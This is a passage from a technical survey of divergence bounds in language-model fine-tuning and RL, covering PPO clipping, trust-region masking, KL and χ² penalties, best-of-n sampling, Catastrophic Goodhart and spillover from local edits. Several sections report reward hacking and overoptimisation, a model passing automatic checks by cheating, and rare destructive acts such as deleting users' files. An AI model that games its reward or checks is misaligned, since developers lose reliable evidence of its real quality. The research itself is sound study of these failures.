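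Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published in 2017, uses a rule that needs less computation. Once a sampled token's ratio has left a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that training favours, the token stops contributing to the update. Its ratio can still move further, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a step can go arbitrarily far past the range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that even keeping the ratio inside the range does not bound the KL divergence, because unsampled tokens can still lose almost all of their probability.

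### Many small steps can travel far

TV obeys the *triangle inequality*, so the total change is at most the sum of the changes in the individual steps:

TV(π_K, π₀) ≤ TV(π₁, π₀) + TV(π₂, π₁) + … + TV(π_K, π_K₋₁)

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per update allows a TV distance of up to 0.071. After 15 updates, these limits add up to more than 1, which makes the bound vacuous because TV distance can't exceed 1. Over TRPO's 200 updates, they would add up to 14, even for a single action.

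KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so adding up the divergences of successive fine-tuning steps can greatly understate the divergence between the first model and the last. For example, if the base model correctly answers a question with a one-token answer half the time, ten steps of 0.01 nats each, all in the same direction, can reduce its accuracy to about 1%. The ten divergences add up to 0.1 nats, but the forward KL between the first model and the last is 1.6 nats. For small steps in a constant direction, this KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

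A trust region moves with the policy, so staying inside it at every update does not keep the model near the base model π₀. A long run may still end close to π₀ if the updates cancel out. A KL penalty towards π₀, which stays fixed, increases with the accumulated distance from it.

### Trust Region Masking

The error bound also becomes very weak over long answers, because it grows with T². *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token. The upper bound on the surrogate's error is then 1,677, although the reward is at most 1.

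Several tighter bounds are possible. The T² factor comes from assuming that the contexts the two policies produce drift apart in proportion to the number of tokens so far. The chain rule and Pinsker's inequality show that the drift grows no faster than the square root of that number. Another bound uses the divergence over the whole answer, which limits the drift at every position.

| Bound on the surrogate's error | Growth with length | Value in the example | Largest KL at any token for a bound of 1 |
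|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, T(T − 1)δ | T² | 1,677 | 0.00000006 |
| Pinsker on the contexts, (4/3)T^1.5 δ | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 0.000003 |
| Mixed with KL over the answer, 2T√(δ · KL) | T | 8.2 | 0.000012 |
| Mixed with TV over the answer, 4Tε · TV | T | 4.1 | 0.000024 |

The values 8.2 and 4.1 need the extra assumption that the KL divergence over the whole answer is 0.01 nats. The value 4.1 also assumes that the TV is 0.05 over the whole answer and at most 0.005 at any token. With that total KL divergence, the average per token is about 40 times smaller than the largest. If every token had the largest divergence, 0.0001 nats, the total would be 0.41 nats, and the best bound from KL alone would be 35. The last column assumes that all the example's KL divergences shrink by the same factor and its TVs by the square root of that factor.

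Even the improved values of the trust-region bound exceed the largest possible reward, so they guarantee almost nothing in this example. The surrogate is a sum over thousands of tokens and can be far larger than any score. The average reward, however, can change by at most 0.05, because that is the TV distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers. A developer who wants to know how far a score can move can therefore apply the TV limit to whole answers and disregard the trust-region bound.

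Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that still depend on the largest divergence at any token, and they prove that no limit on the KL over answers can control this maximum. Suppose a context comes up with probability p, and the two policies have a divergence of 1 nat there and agree everywhere else. By the chain rule, the KL over answers is p, which can shrink towards zero while the largest divergence at a token stays at 1 nat. The average score is then safe because the context rarely comes up, but a user whose prompt leads straight to that context is not protected.

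Li and colleagues were concerned with a mismatch in many training systems, which generate answers with one program and compute updates with another. Small numerical differences between the two programs produce different probabilities even with the same weights. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, such a difference can change which parts are used. One program may then give a token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001.

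Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, compares the two next-token distributions at each token of a sampled answer and drops the entire answer from the update if the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any token. The guarantee holds only if the divergence stays within the threshold in every context the policy can reach, which masking sampled answers does not ensure. Any dropped answer shows that this condition fails and the bound does not apply, so Li and colleagues recommend using the share of accepted answers to check the assumption.

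In tests that trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, PPO's clipping made training less stable, whereas masking kept it stable and improved scores on AIME25, a set of competition problems. The masking threshold was either 0.05 nats at any token or an average of 0.001 nats per token. When both thresholds were doubled, neither worked alone, but the combination did. Even the original thresholds are far looser than the theory requires. For a 4,096-token answer, an average of 0.001 nats per token allows 4.1 nats in total, about twice the level at which Pinsker's inequality stops giving a useful bound. The stable runs are evidence that the method works in practice, but they don't show that its guarantee held.

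### Limiting TV instead of probability ratios

Qi and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate's error is at most four times the expected sum of the TVs at each token, so the bound needs no maximum over tokens. This bound grows with T instead of T², but it is still 82 for 4,096 tokens with a TV of 0.005 each. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) uses a limit on this sum as its trust region, which also limits the TV between whole answers for that update.

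Their main objection to PPO is that a probability ratio is a poor measure of change. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the range PPO usually allows, even though the probability has fallen by 19 percentage points. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, even though the probability has risen by only about one percentage point. The tokens most often affected by clipping included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter in reasoning.

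Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks a token's update only if the update would push the token's probability further from its value under the old policy and the TV at that token already exceeds a threshold. Computing the full TV takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability, which is never more than the true TV. A version that tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about equally well.

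To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should bring its score close to 100%. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. Training also collapsed when they measured the change from probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those from the program that generated the answers.

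Very few updates caused the instability. In an unstable method, the researchers blocked only updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them was enough to stabilise training.

In five larger experiments, DPPO also learned faster and scored higher on competition mathematics than GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO. Its TV thresholds were 0.15 to 0.2 per token. If the TV were 0.2 at every one of 4,096 tokens, the T² bound would be about 1.3 million. The theory supports limiting TV, but the evidence for these thresholds comes from experiments.

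Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object to using one threshold for all token positions. An early change affects the context of every later token, so its contribution to the bound on the surrogate's error grows with the number of tokens still to come. The chain rule, by contrast, weights all positions equally. Their algorithm limits changes to early tokens more strictly and also limits the average change over the answer so far. It achieved the best average scores on three years of AIME problems at each model size they tried.

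An experiment by Qi and colleagues also shows that a model can get worse over many updates even when each update is limited. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPPO to maximise the score of a reward model, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. After 150 steps, the length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59% to 81%. By step 450 the reward had risen further, from 51 to 70, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute this to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without giving better answers.

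## What a KL penalty promises when a model is trained on a reward

A developer who trains with a KL penalty chooses β before training starts. If the reward has a fixed range, β alone limits how far the trained model can move from the base model on the training prompts. At the small values of β that developers often use, this limit is too loose to guarantee that the model keeps any other skill. If the reward has no fixed range, whether the penalty limits anything depends on the tails of the reward's distribution.

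### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, training maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the base model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescaling them to sum to 1:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms in ln π₀ cancel and leave

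J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum.

Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities under π*. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reads this formula as Bayes' theorem, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. Training then amounts to *variational inference*, a search for the weights whose distribution is closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is the standard justification for variational inference.

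Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. If only one answer has the highest reward, the model gives it every time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Collapse may be harmless for a sum with one right answer, but it is a serious problem for a model that should write varied stories.

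### What β guarantees

The base model pays no penalty, so its objective is just its average reward. Suppose that the trained policy does no worse on the objective. Then

β · KL(π‖π₀) ≤ E_π[r] − E_π₀[r]

and so the KL divergence is at most the gain in reward divided by β. If the reward has a range of R, the gain is at most R and the divergence at most R/β.

Pinsker's inequality adds a second limit. It bounds the gain by R√(KL/2), and combining this with the line above gives KL ≤ R²/(2β²).

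For the exact optimum π*, the second limit is four times smaller. Let t = 1/β and increase t from zero, so that π* starts at the base model and moves away from it. The divergence KL(π*‖π₀) equals t times the average reward under π*, minus ln Z. Its derivative with respect to t is t times the variance of the reward under π*. A quantity with a range of R has a variance of at most R²/4, so integrating from 0 to 1/β gives

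KL(π*‖π₀) ≤ R²/(8β²)

The table combines these limits for a reward between 0 and 1.

| β | Largest KL, any policy no worse than the base model (nats) | Largest KL, exact optimum (nats) | Pinsker's limit on TV, exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 3.2 (vacuous) |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2.2 (vacuous) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

According to Lambert, the public training code open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. This allows a KL divergence of up to 20 nats, ten times the level at which Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous. A tighter inequality would not help much, because the outputs can in fact change almost completely. If the base model earns the reward in one answer out of 22,000, the exact optimum for β = 0.05 earns it in all but one out of 22,000.

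Only the ratio R/β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The formulas also require β to multiply the KL divergence of the whole answer, measured in nats. If the software averages the penalty over the tokens of a 1,000-token answer instead of summing it, the effective β is 1,000 times smaller.

After training, a developer can replace R with the measured gain. If accuracy on the training prompts rose from 60% to 80% with β = 0.05, and the trained model scores no worse than the base model on the penalized objective, the divergence is at most 0.2/0.05, or 4 nats. This is tighter than the earlier bound of 20 nats, but Pinsker's inequality still gives a total-variation bound above 1, which is vacuous because the distance can never exceed 1.

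A β of 2.5 would limit the change in any bounded score to ten percentage points, including the reward, so training could raise accuracy by at most ten points. More generally, if accuracy on the training prompts rises by 30 points, the TV on those prompts is at least 0.3, so a TV bound can't guarantee that another score on them will change by less than 30 points. A developer who wants a large gain on the training task therefore has to look for a small divergence on other prompts, where the penalty doesn't apply.

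### Right-or-wrong rewards

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, we can say more about the optimum. Suppose the base model succeeds with probability p on some prompt. The optimum multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so its success rate is

q = p · exp(1/β) / [1 − p + p · exp(1/β)]

The relative probabilities among the right answers stay the same, as do those among the wrong ones. The divergence therefore comes entirely from the shift in total probability from wrong answers to right ones, and KL(π*‖π₀) = kl(q, p). It grows as β falls but never exceeds ln(1/p), its value at q = 1. This limit is 0.11 nats if the base model succeeds 90% of the time, 0.69 nats for 50% and 4.6 nats for 1%.

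As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on a right answer. Sampling from the base model until a right answer comes up gives the same distribution. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar target for a chatbot that must never swear, in which answers with a curse word get zero probability and all others keep their relative probabilities.

The TV between the optimum and the base model is exactly q − p, the gain in accuracy. The average of any other bounded score on the same prompt can therefore change by at most q − p times the score's range. If the base model was right 90% of the time, q − p is at most ten percentage points, however small β is.

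Training may not end at this optimum. A model that always gives the same right answer y, in the same words, earns the full reward of 1 and has a divergence of ln(1/π₀(y)). If this is 5 nats more than the optimum's divergence, the extra penalty at β = 0.05 is only 0.25. At β = 0 there is no penalty, so this model does as well on the objective as one that varies its right answers.

### Rewards without a fixed range

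The reward models in RLHF usually end in a linear layer that can output any number. R is then infinite and the limit R/β says nothing. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, replaces the range with the condition from the *DSO* theorem, that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In symbols, a reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if, for answers from the base model and every number λ,

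ln E[exp(λ(r − average r))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

For such a reward,

|E_π[r] − E_π₀[r]| ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π‖π₀))

The upper limit follows from the formula for the optimum. Since J(π) is never more than β ln Z, the gain in reward is at most β · KL + σ²/(2β) for every positive β. This holds whether or not training used a penalty, so we can choose the β that minimizes this bound, σ/√(2·KL), which gives the limit above. The same argument applied to −r limits how far the reward can fall.

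At 8 nats, this allows the average reward to rise by four standard deviations. If the base model's rewards are exactly normally distributed, the optimum reaches the limit for every β. If extreme rewards are somewhat more common (a *sub-gamma* tail), Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence to the limit. Mroueh and Nitsure later published a revised version under the same title.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in experiments that the measured reward rises roughly with √KL, both in RL and in best-of-n sampling. Korbak and colleagues noted that their Bayesian account could not yet explain a similar finding from another RLHF project. In Mroueh's analysis, the square-root limit follows from the tails of the base model's rewards, and a better training algorithm can't exceed it.

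A penalty still limits the divergence for sub-Gaussian rewards. Combining βKL ≤ gain with the square-root limit gives KL ≤ 2σ²/β², but this bound is 800 nats when σ = 1 and β = 0.05.

### Best-of-n sampling

The limit on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling given earlier has a short proof. Arrange the answers by reward along a scale u from 0 to 1, and give each answer a stretch as long as its probability under the base model. Sampling from the base model is then the same as drawing u uniformly and reading off the answer at that point. The best of n answers lies at the largest of n such draws. This is below a given value only if all n draws are, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two distributions of u is

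∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Recording only the answer discards the exact position within that answer's stretch, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence between the answers is at most this value. With two equally likely answers, different rewards and n = 2, the divergence is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. The divergence equals the formula's value if the rewards vary continuously and each belongs to a single answer. Earlier work had assumed that each reward belongs to a single answer. Mroueh proves the bound without this assumption and derives a similar bound for TV.

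| n | Largest KL (nats) | Largest TV | Largest gain in a sub-Gaussian reward | Average gain if rewards are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.62 σ | 0.56 σ |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.67 σ | 1.54 σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.95 | 2.69 σ | 2.51 σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.99 | 3.44 σ | 3.24 σ |

For normally distributed rewards, best-of-n sampling comes within about ten per cent of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence. It also never makes an answer more than n times as probable as it was under the original model.

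Mroueh uses the limit on TV to relate the reward model to the true reward it is meant to predict. If the two differ by at most ε on every answer, the error has a range of 2ε, so the gains in the two rewards differ by at most 2ε times the TV. This assumption is strong because it covers every answer the trained model could produce, including nonsense that nobody has scored.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

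In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward U as the true utility V plus an error X, and study the case where X has no limit. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

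The construction makes answers with an enormous reward slightly less rare. For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Its average is then 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Each row of the table describes a policy that raises the probability of errors above some threshold without changing the relative probabilities of errors on the same side of it.

| Threshold | Probability under the base model | Probability under the new policy | KL (nats) | Rise in average error |
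|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 150 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.00001 | 0.00043 | 1,500 |

In each successive row, the KL divergence is lower and the measured reward is higher. Making an output more likely adds a KL divergence of roughly its new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew. In a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than the reward. By contrast, a sub-Gaussian reward with σ = 0.87 could gain at most 0.17 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

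No value of β prevents this. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for π* does not define a distribution and the penalised objective has no maximum.

The true utility V hardly changes. If V lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits its change to 0.1 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, so it can't collapse while the divergence stays small. The limit in the first row is even lower because the policy moves only 0.001 of the probability. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed utility without a fixed range returns to the base model's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. The catastrophe in the name is therefore that training greatly increases the measured reward with almost no gain in true utility.

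This protection has two limits. When the KL divergence reaches several nats, Pinsker's inequality no longer rules out a collapse. And if the true utility has a heavy tail of losses that a bounded score can't represent, such as rare answers that cause enormous damage, the same construction with the sign reversed produces a huge expected loss at a tiny KL divergence.

The result is more hopeful when the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent of each other. If the utility also has no upper limit, the utility of the optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result requires independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the utility follows a standard normal distribution and the reward has a normal error with standard deviation 2, but only where the utility is between −1 and 1. The reward is correct on average at every level of utility, but the highest rewards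 come almost entirely from the range with errors, so selecting for them can't raise the average utility above 1.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find the policies in their proof. If a developer maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with a fixed weight, they think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still improve the true utility. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. They argue from a toy model, without proving it, that the policy in such a run can raise its reward with little extra divergence by making rare exploits more extreme, and may give up quality to keep the divergence at its target.

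A bounded reward rules out the problem, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a clipped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

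Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with an unusually high reward. The best one scored about 2.2, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about exp(−1340). Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. A heavy tail would show the opposite pattern, with a huge gain in reward for a small KL divergence. A better search might still find a heavy tail, because there are far too many possible sequences to check.

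A model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards can't have a heavy tail in the mathematical sense. In practice, the tail can still behave like a heavy one over the range that training can reach, if the largest rewards are big enough and common enough.

Light tails do not prove that a reward model is safe to optimise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed *overoptimisation*, in which the true reward rises and then falls as the measured reward keeps growing. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility are not independent in practice, so that answers with a large positive error also tend to be bad.

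Later work has not found a naturally heavy-tailed reward model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. For their experiments, they artificially made the tails heavier and also attacked reward models with chosen token sequences.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the reward distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found that the tails varied widely. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy" in a different sense, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. Their measurements therefore don't test the condition in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which a bounded reward can never meet.

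### The case for χ² regularisation

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it charges little for making a very rare answer much more common. The *χ² divergence* averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, this adds about 0.007 nats to the KL divergence but about 1 to the χ² divergence. The policy in the first row of the Goodhart table has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and a χ² divergence of about a million.

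By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity x changes by at most

√(χ²(π‖π₀) · variance of x under the base model)

The χ² bound needs only a finite variance. In the Goodhart example, a χ² divergence of 0.04 would limit the rise in the error to 0.17, despite the heavy tail. The bound also suits how developers build reward models, because they can measure a reward model's error on answers from the base model, and the χ² divergence limits how much larger the error can be on answers from the fine-tuned model.

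Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this argument to training on a fixed set of human comparisons. With only a KL penalty, the optimal model can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as probable as it was before training. Adding a χ² penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are roughly 485 million and 21.

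Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the KL penalty and a combined χ² and KL penalty with four possible answers. In one version, the base model gives a mediocre answer 50% of the time, a good answer 5%, a bad answer 5%, and a fourth answer, as worthless as the bad one, 40%. The comparisons happen to include neither the good answer nor the bad one, so a reward model fitted to them may wrongly give the bad one the top score. If it does, with β = 0.1, the optimal model under the KL penalty gives the bad answer 94% of the time. Under the combined penalty, the optimal model gives the bad answer 26% of the time and the mediocre answer 72%. A larger β would improve the result under the KL penalty here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which the KL penalty does not do comparably well at any β.

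Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They compared the two by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries. The figures are win rates against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
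| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO held up much better under long training and a low β. At the usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one pass, the two were within the margin of error. The same β also means a stronger penalty in χPO, and its measured KL divergence was much lower. The experiment thus shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β, but not that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

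Hsu and colleagues argue that χ² regularisation can be too cautious. They studied methods that sample many answers and use reward to choose among them, without further training. Methods based on the KL divergence, including best-of-n, raised accuracy at first, then lost some of the gain as the number of samples grew towards 1,024. The χ² method avoided this loss but stopped improving early. In their analysis, KL methods work better when high-scoring answers are rare, and χ² works better when many answers score near the maximum and the reward model's errors matter more. Their method estimates how rare high-scoring answers are for each prompt and uses this to pick a divergence between KL and χ². It reached higher true rewards than the χ² method, although the estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples.

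Zhang and colleagues generalise the χ² penalty using the Rényi divergence, a family with an adjustable order α. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. For any order above 1, they prove a finite limit on the gain in reward for a class of heavy-tailed rewards for which the KL penalty fails. In their experiments, higher orders kept the measured reward closer to the true one than KL did. They had to create the heavy tails themselves, so the experiments show that the remedy works but not how often a developer would need it.

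### Which training recipes keep the penalty

Few developers still adjust β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Lambert reports that developers have gone back to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the penalty.

GLM-5's developers left out the KL penalty so that the model would improve faster during RL. The recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 don't keep a reference policy at all. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

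Long tasks have also changed which problems arise in training. In TMax, training was stable when the agent took fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10. The main problem was the mismatch between the generating and training programs, which Li and colleagues were also concerned about. A penalty towards the base model doesn't address this mismatch. Recent recipes instead limit the divergence from the policy that generated the answers, as DPPO does.

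Lambert considers automatic checks much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. Rewards from a check that returns 0 or 1 also can't have the heavy tail that the result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* requires, although a model may still learn to pass the check by cheating.

Even in RLHF, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes, the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. At the same divergence, the penalty can yield more measured reward than early stopping does, but no more true reward.

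Lowering β from 0.05 to zero removes a guarantee that was already vacuous. The penalty may still have limited how far the model moved in practice, and only trials can show by how much. Without the penalty, the divergence does not necessarily grow steadily. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes on OLMo-2-7B, an open base model, with β at zero, in which the measured KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing.

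## Constructed cases in which a small divergence hides a large loss

A fine-tuned model can stay within the divergence bound and still do serious damage. The loss may fall on a few rare prompts or on prompts where the divergence was not measured, or it may come from rare but very harmful answers. Some losses appear only over many answers or after further training.

### Rare prompts

Suppose fine-tuning completely changes the answers to one prompt in 10,000, with a reverse KL of 10 nats on each, and leaves all other answers unchanged. The average reverse KL is then 0.001 nats, and average accuracy can change by at most 0.01 percentage points because so few prompts are affected. On those prompts, however, 10 nats is enough to reduce accuracy from 99.99% to zero. If they are the only prompts about some rare disease, the model could lose the ability to answer any of its questions about that disease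 correctly.

The proof holds here, but the step that averages over prompts hides the loss. A developer who cares about a particular group of prompts can recover a limit for it. If the group makes up a share w of the measured prompts, its average KL is at most the overall average divided by w, because KL is never negative. Pinsker's inequality then gives

|change in average score on the group| ≤ √(average KL / (2w))

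For an overall average of 0.001 nats, the limits are:

| Share of prompts in the group | Largest average KL on the group (nats) | Largest change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 7 points |
| 1% | 0.1 | 22 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 71 points |
| 0.01% | 10 | 224 points (vacuous) |

Sampling makes the problem worse. A developer who measures the divergence on 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing all the affected ones and reporting a divergence of zero. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

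Edits to single facts come close to this construction. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a language model and then tried to adapt an interpretability tool to the edited model, using general Wikipedia text. All 20 runs met the stopping rule at the first check, because a single edit leaves the average prediction error on such text almost unchanged. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes the same difficulty for harmful behaviour. Much of the deployment risk often comes from the few queries most likely to trigger the behaviour, so a developer who expects 10,000 queries should look at the 99.99th percentile of the queries' probabilities of triggering it.

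### Prompts outside the measurement

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on English prompts and measures the KL divergence only on those prompts. The fine-tuned model answers every English prompt exactly as before but replies to every French prompt with a blank line. The measured KL is zero, while accuracy on French questions has fallen from 80% to zero. Pinsker's inequality still holds for each French prompt, but the divergence there is large and the developer never measured it.

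If the measured prompts and the prompts that matter have similar distributions, some of the guarantee survives. For a score between 0 and 1,

average change on the prompts that matter ≤ √(average KL on the measured prompts / 2) + TV between the two distributions of prompts

If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats on the measured prompts and the TV distance between the prompt distributions is 0.2, a score can change by up to 30 points.

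Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a related result for developers who no longer have a model's original alignment data and use a substitute during fine-tuning. Their bound on the loss of alignment also includes the TV between the original and substitute prompts, along with terms for differences in the answers. In tests with Llama-2-7B, the original data preserved alignment best. Matching the prompts was not enough when the answers differed, since two substitutes had identical prompts but the one with answers from GPT-4, which had also written the original answers, preserved alignment better.

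### The spillover theorem

The French example does not show whether fine-tuning on a few prompts would change answers to other prompts. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that under certain conditions it must. They call this change *spillover*.

Keeping a model's weights close to their old values does not prevent a change to one output from spilling over to others. In a linear model, the output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The smallest weight change that raises the output by 1 for the input (1, 0) raises the first weight by 1. This also raises the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, which was not intended. If all inputs are 100 times as large, so that they are (100, 0) and (60, 80), the first weight has to rise by only 0.01, but the second output still rises by 0.6.

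In a non-linear model, the gradient of an output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. The gradients for the fine-tuning examples span the *fine-tuning tangent space*, which contains the directions in which training initially moves the weights. The *tangent-space overlap*, γ, measures how strongly a move in these directions changes outputs on the evaluation inputs. More precisely, γ² is a lower limit on the average squared change per unit of squared movement, in whichever of these directions affects those outputs least. With the outputs on their ordinary scale, the theorem states that

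½ · average squared change in outputs on the evaluation inputs ≥ c · (γ · ‖r₀‖ / σ)²

Here r₀ is the vector of the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, σ is the fastest rate at which moving the weights can change the outputs on those examples, and c is a constant. The ratio ‖r₀‖/σ is roughly the shortest distance the weights must move to fit the examples, and γ converts that distance into a change elsewhere.

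The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Gradient descent minimises the squared error and ends up fitting the examples.
- There are far fewer examples than weights, and no example's gradient is a combination of the others'.
- Training is in the *lazy regime*, in which the weights move so little that the model behaves almost like a linear function of them.
- The gradients change smoothly as the weights move, and the initial errors are small enough for the linear approximation to hold.
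- The overlap γ is above zero.

Since γ depends on the least affected direction, the bound weakens as the number of examples grows, so this is a result about fine-tuning on a few examples.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network and a model with one attention layer followed by a small network. They trained each on artificial data from two populations, changed the labels of 8 to 100 examples from the first population, and fine-tuned on these. They then measured how much the outputs changed on the second population. With 32 examples, the average squared change in the attention model's outputs rose from 0.006 when the populations shared no directions to 0.149 when they shared all of them. Penalizing the distance between old and new weights made the weights move considerably less, but outputs on the second population still changed a lot when the overlap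 was large.

The theorem doesn't yet establish how much spillover to expect in a language model. It concerns squared error, not the losses used to train language models, and the outputs on other inputs may improve. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming their explanation for real language models needs a more detailed study. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports 10,000 factual edits to LLaMA and GPT-J. The kinds of edit that were more likely to succeed also did more damage to unrelated facts, while the kinds that tended to fail did little. This fits the idea that a model's answers are hard to change in isolation, but it does not test the theorem.

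### Rare acts

Suppose the base model does something disastrous, such as deleting a user's files, in one answer in a million. By the two-outcome formula, a reverse KL of 0.01 nats allows this rate to rise to about 1,600 in a million. Accuracy would barely change, since only 0.16% of answers are affected. But if each disaster costs $10 million, the expected cost per answer rises from $10 to almost $16,000.

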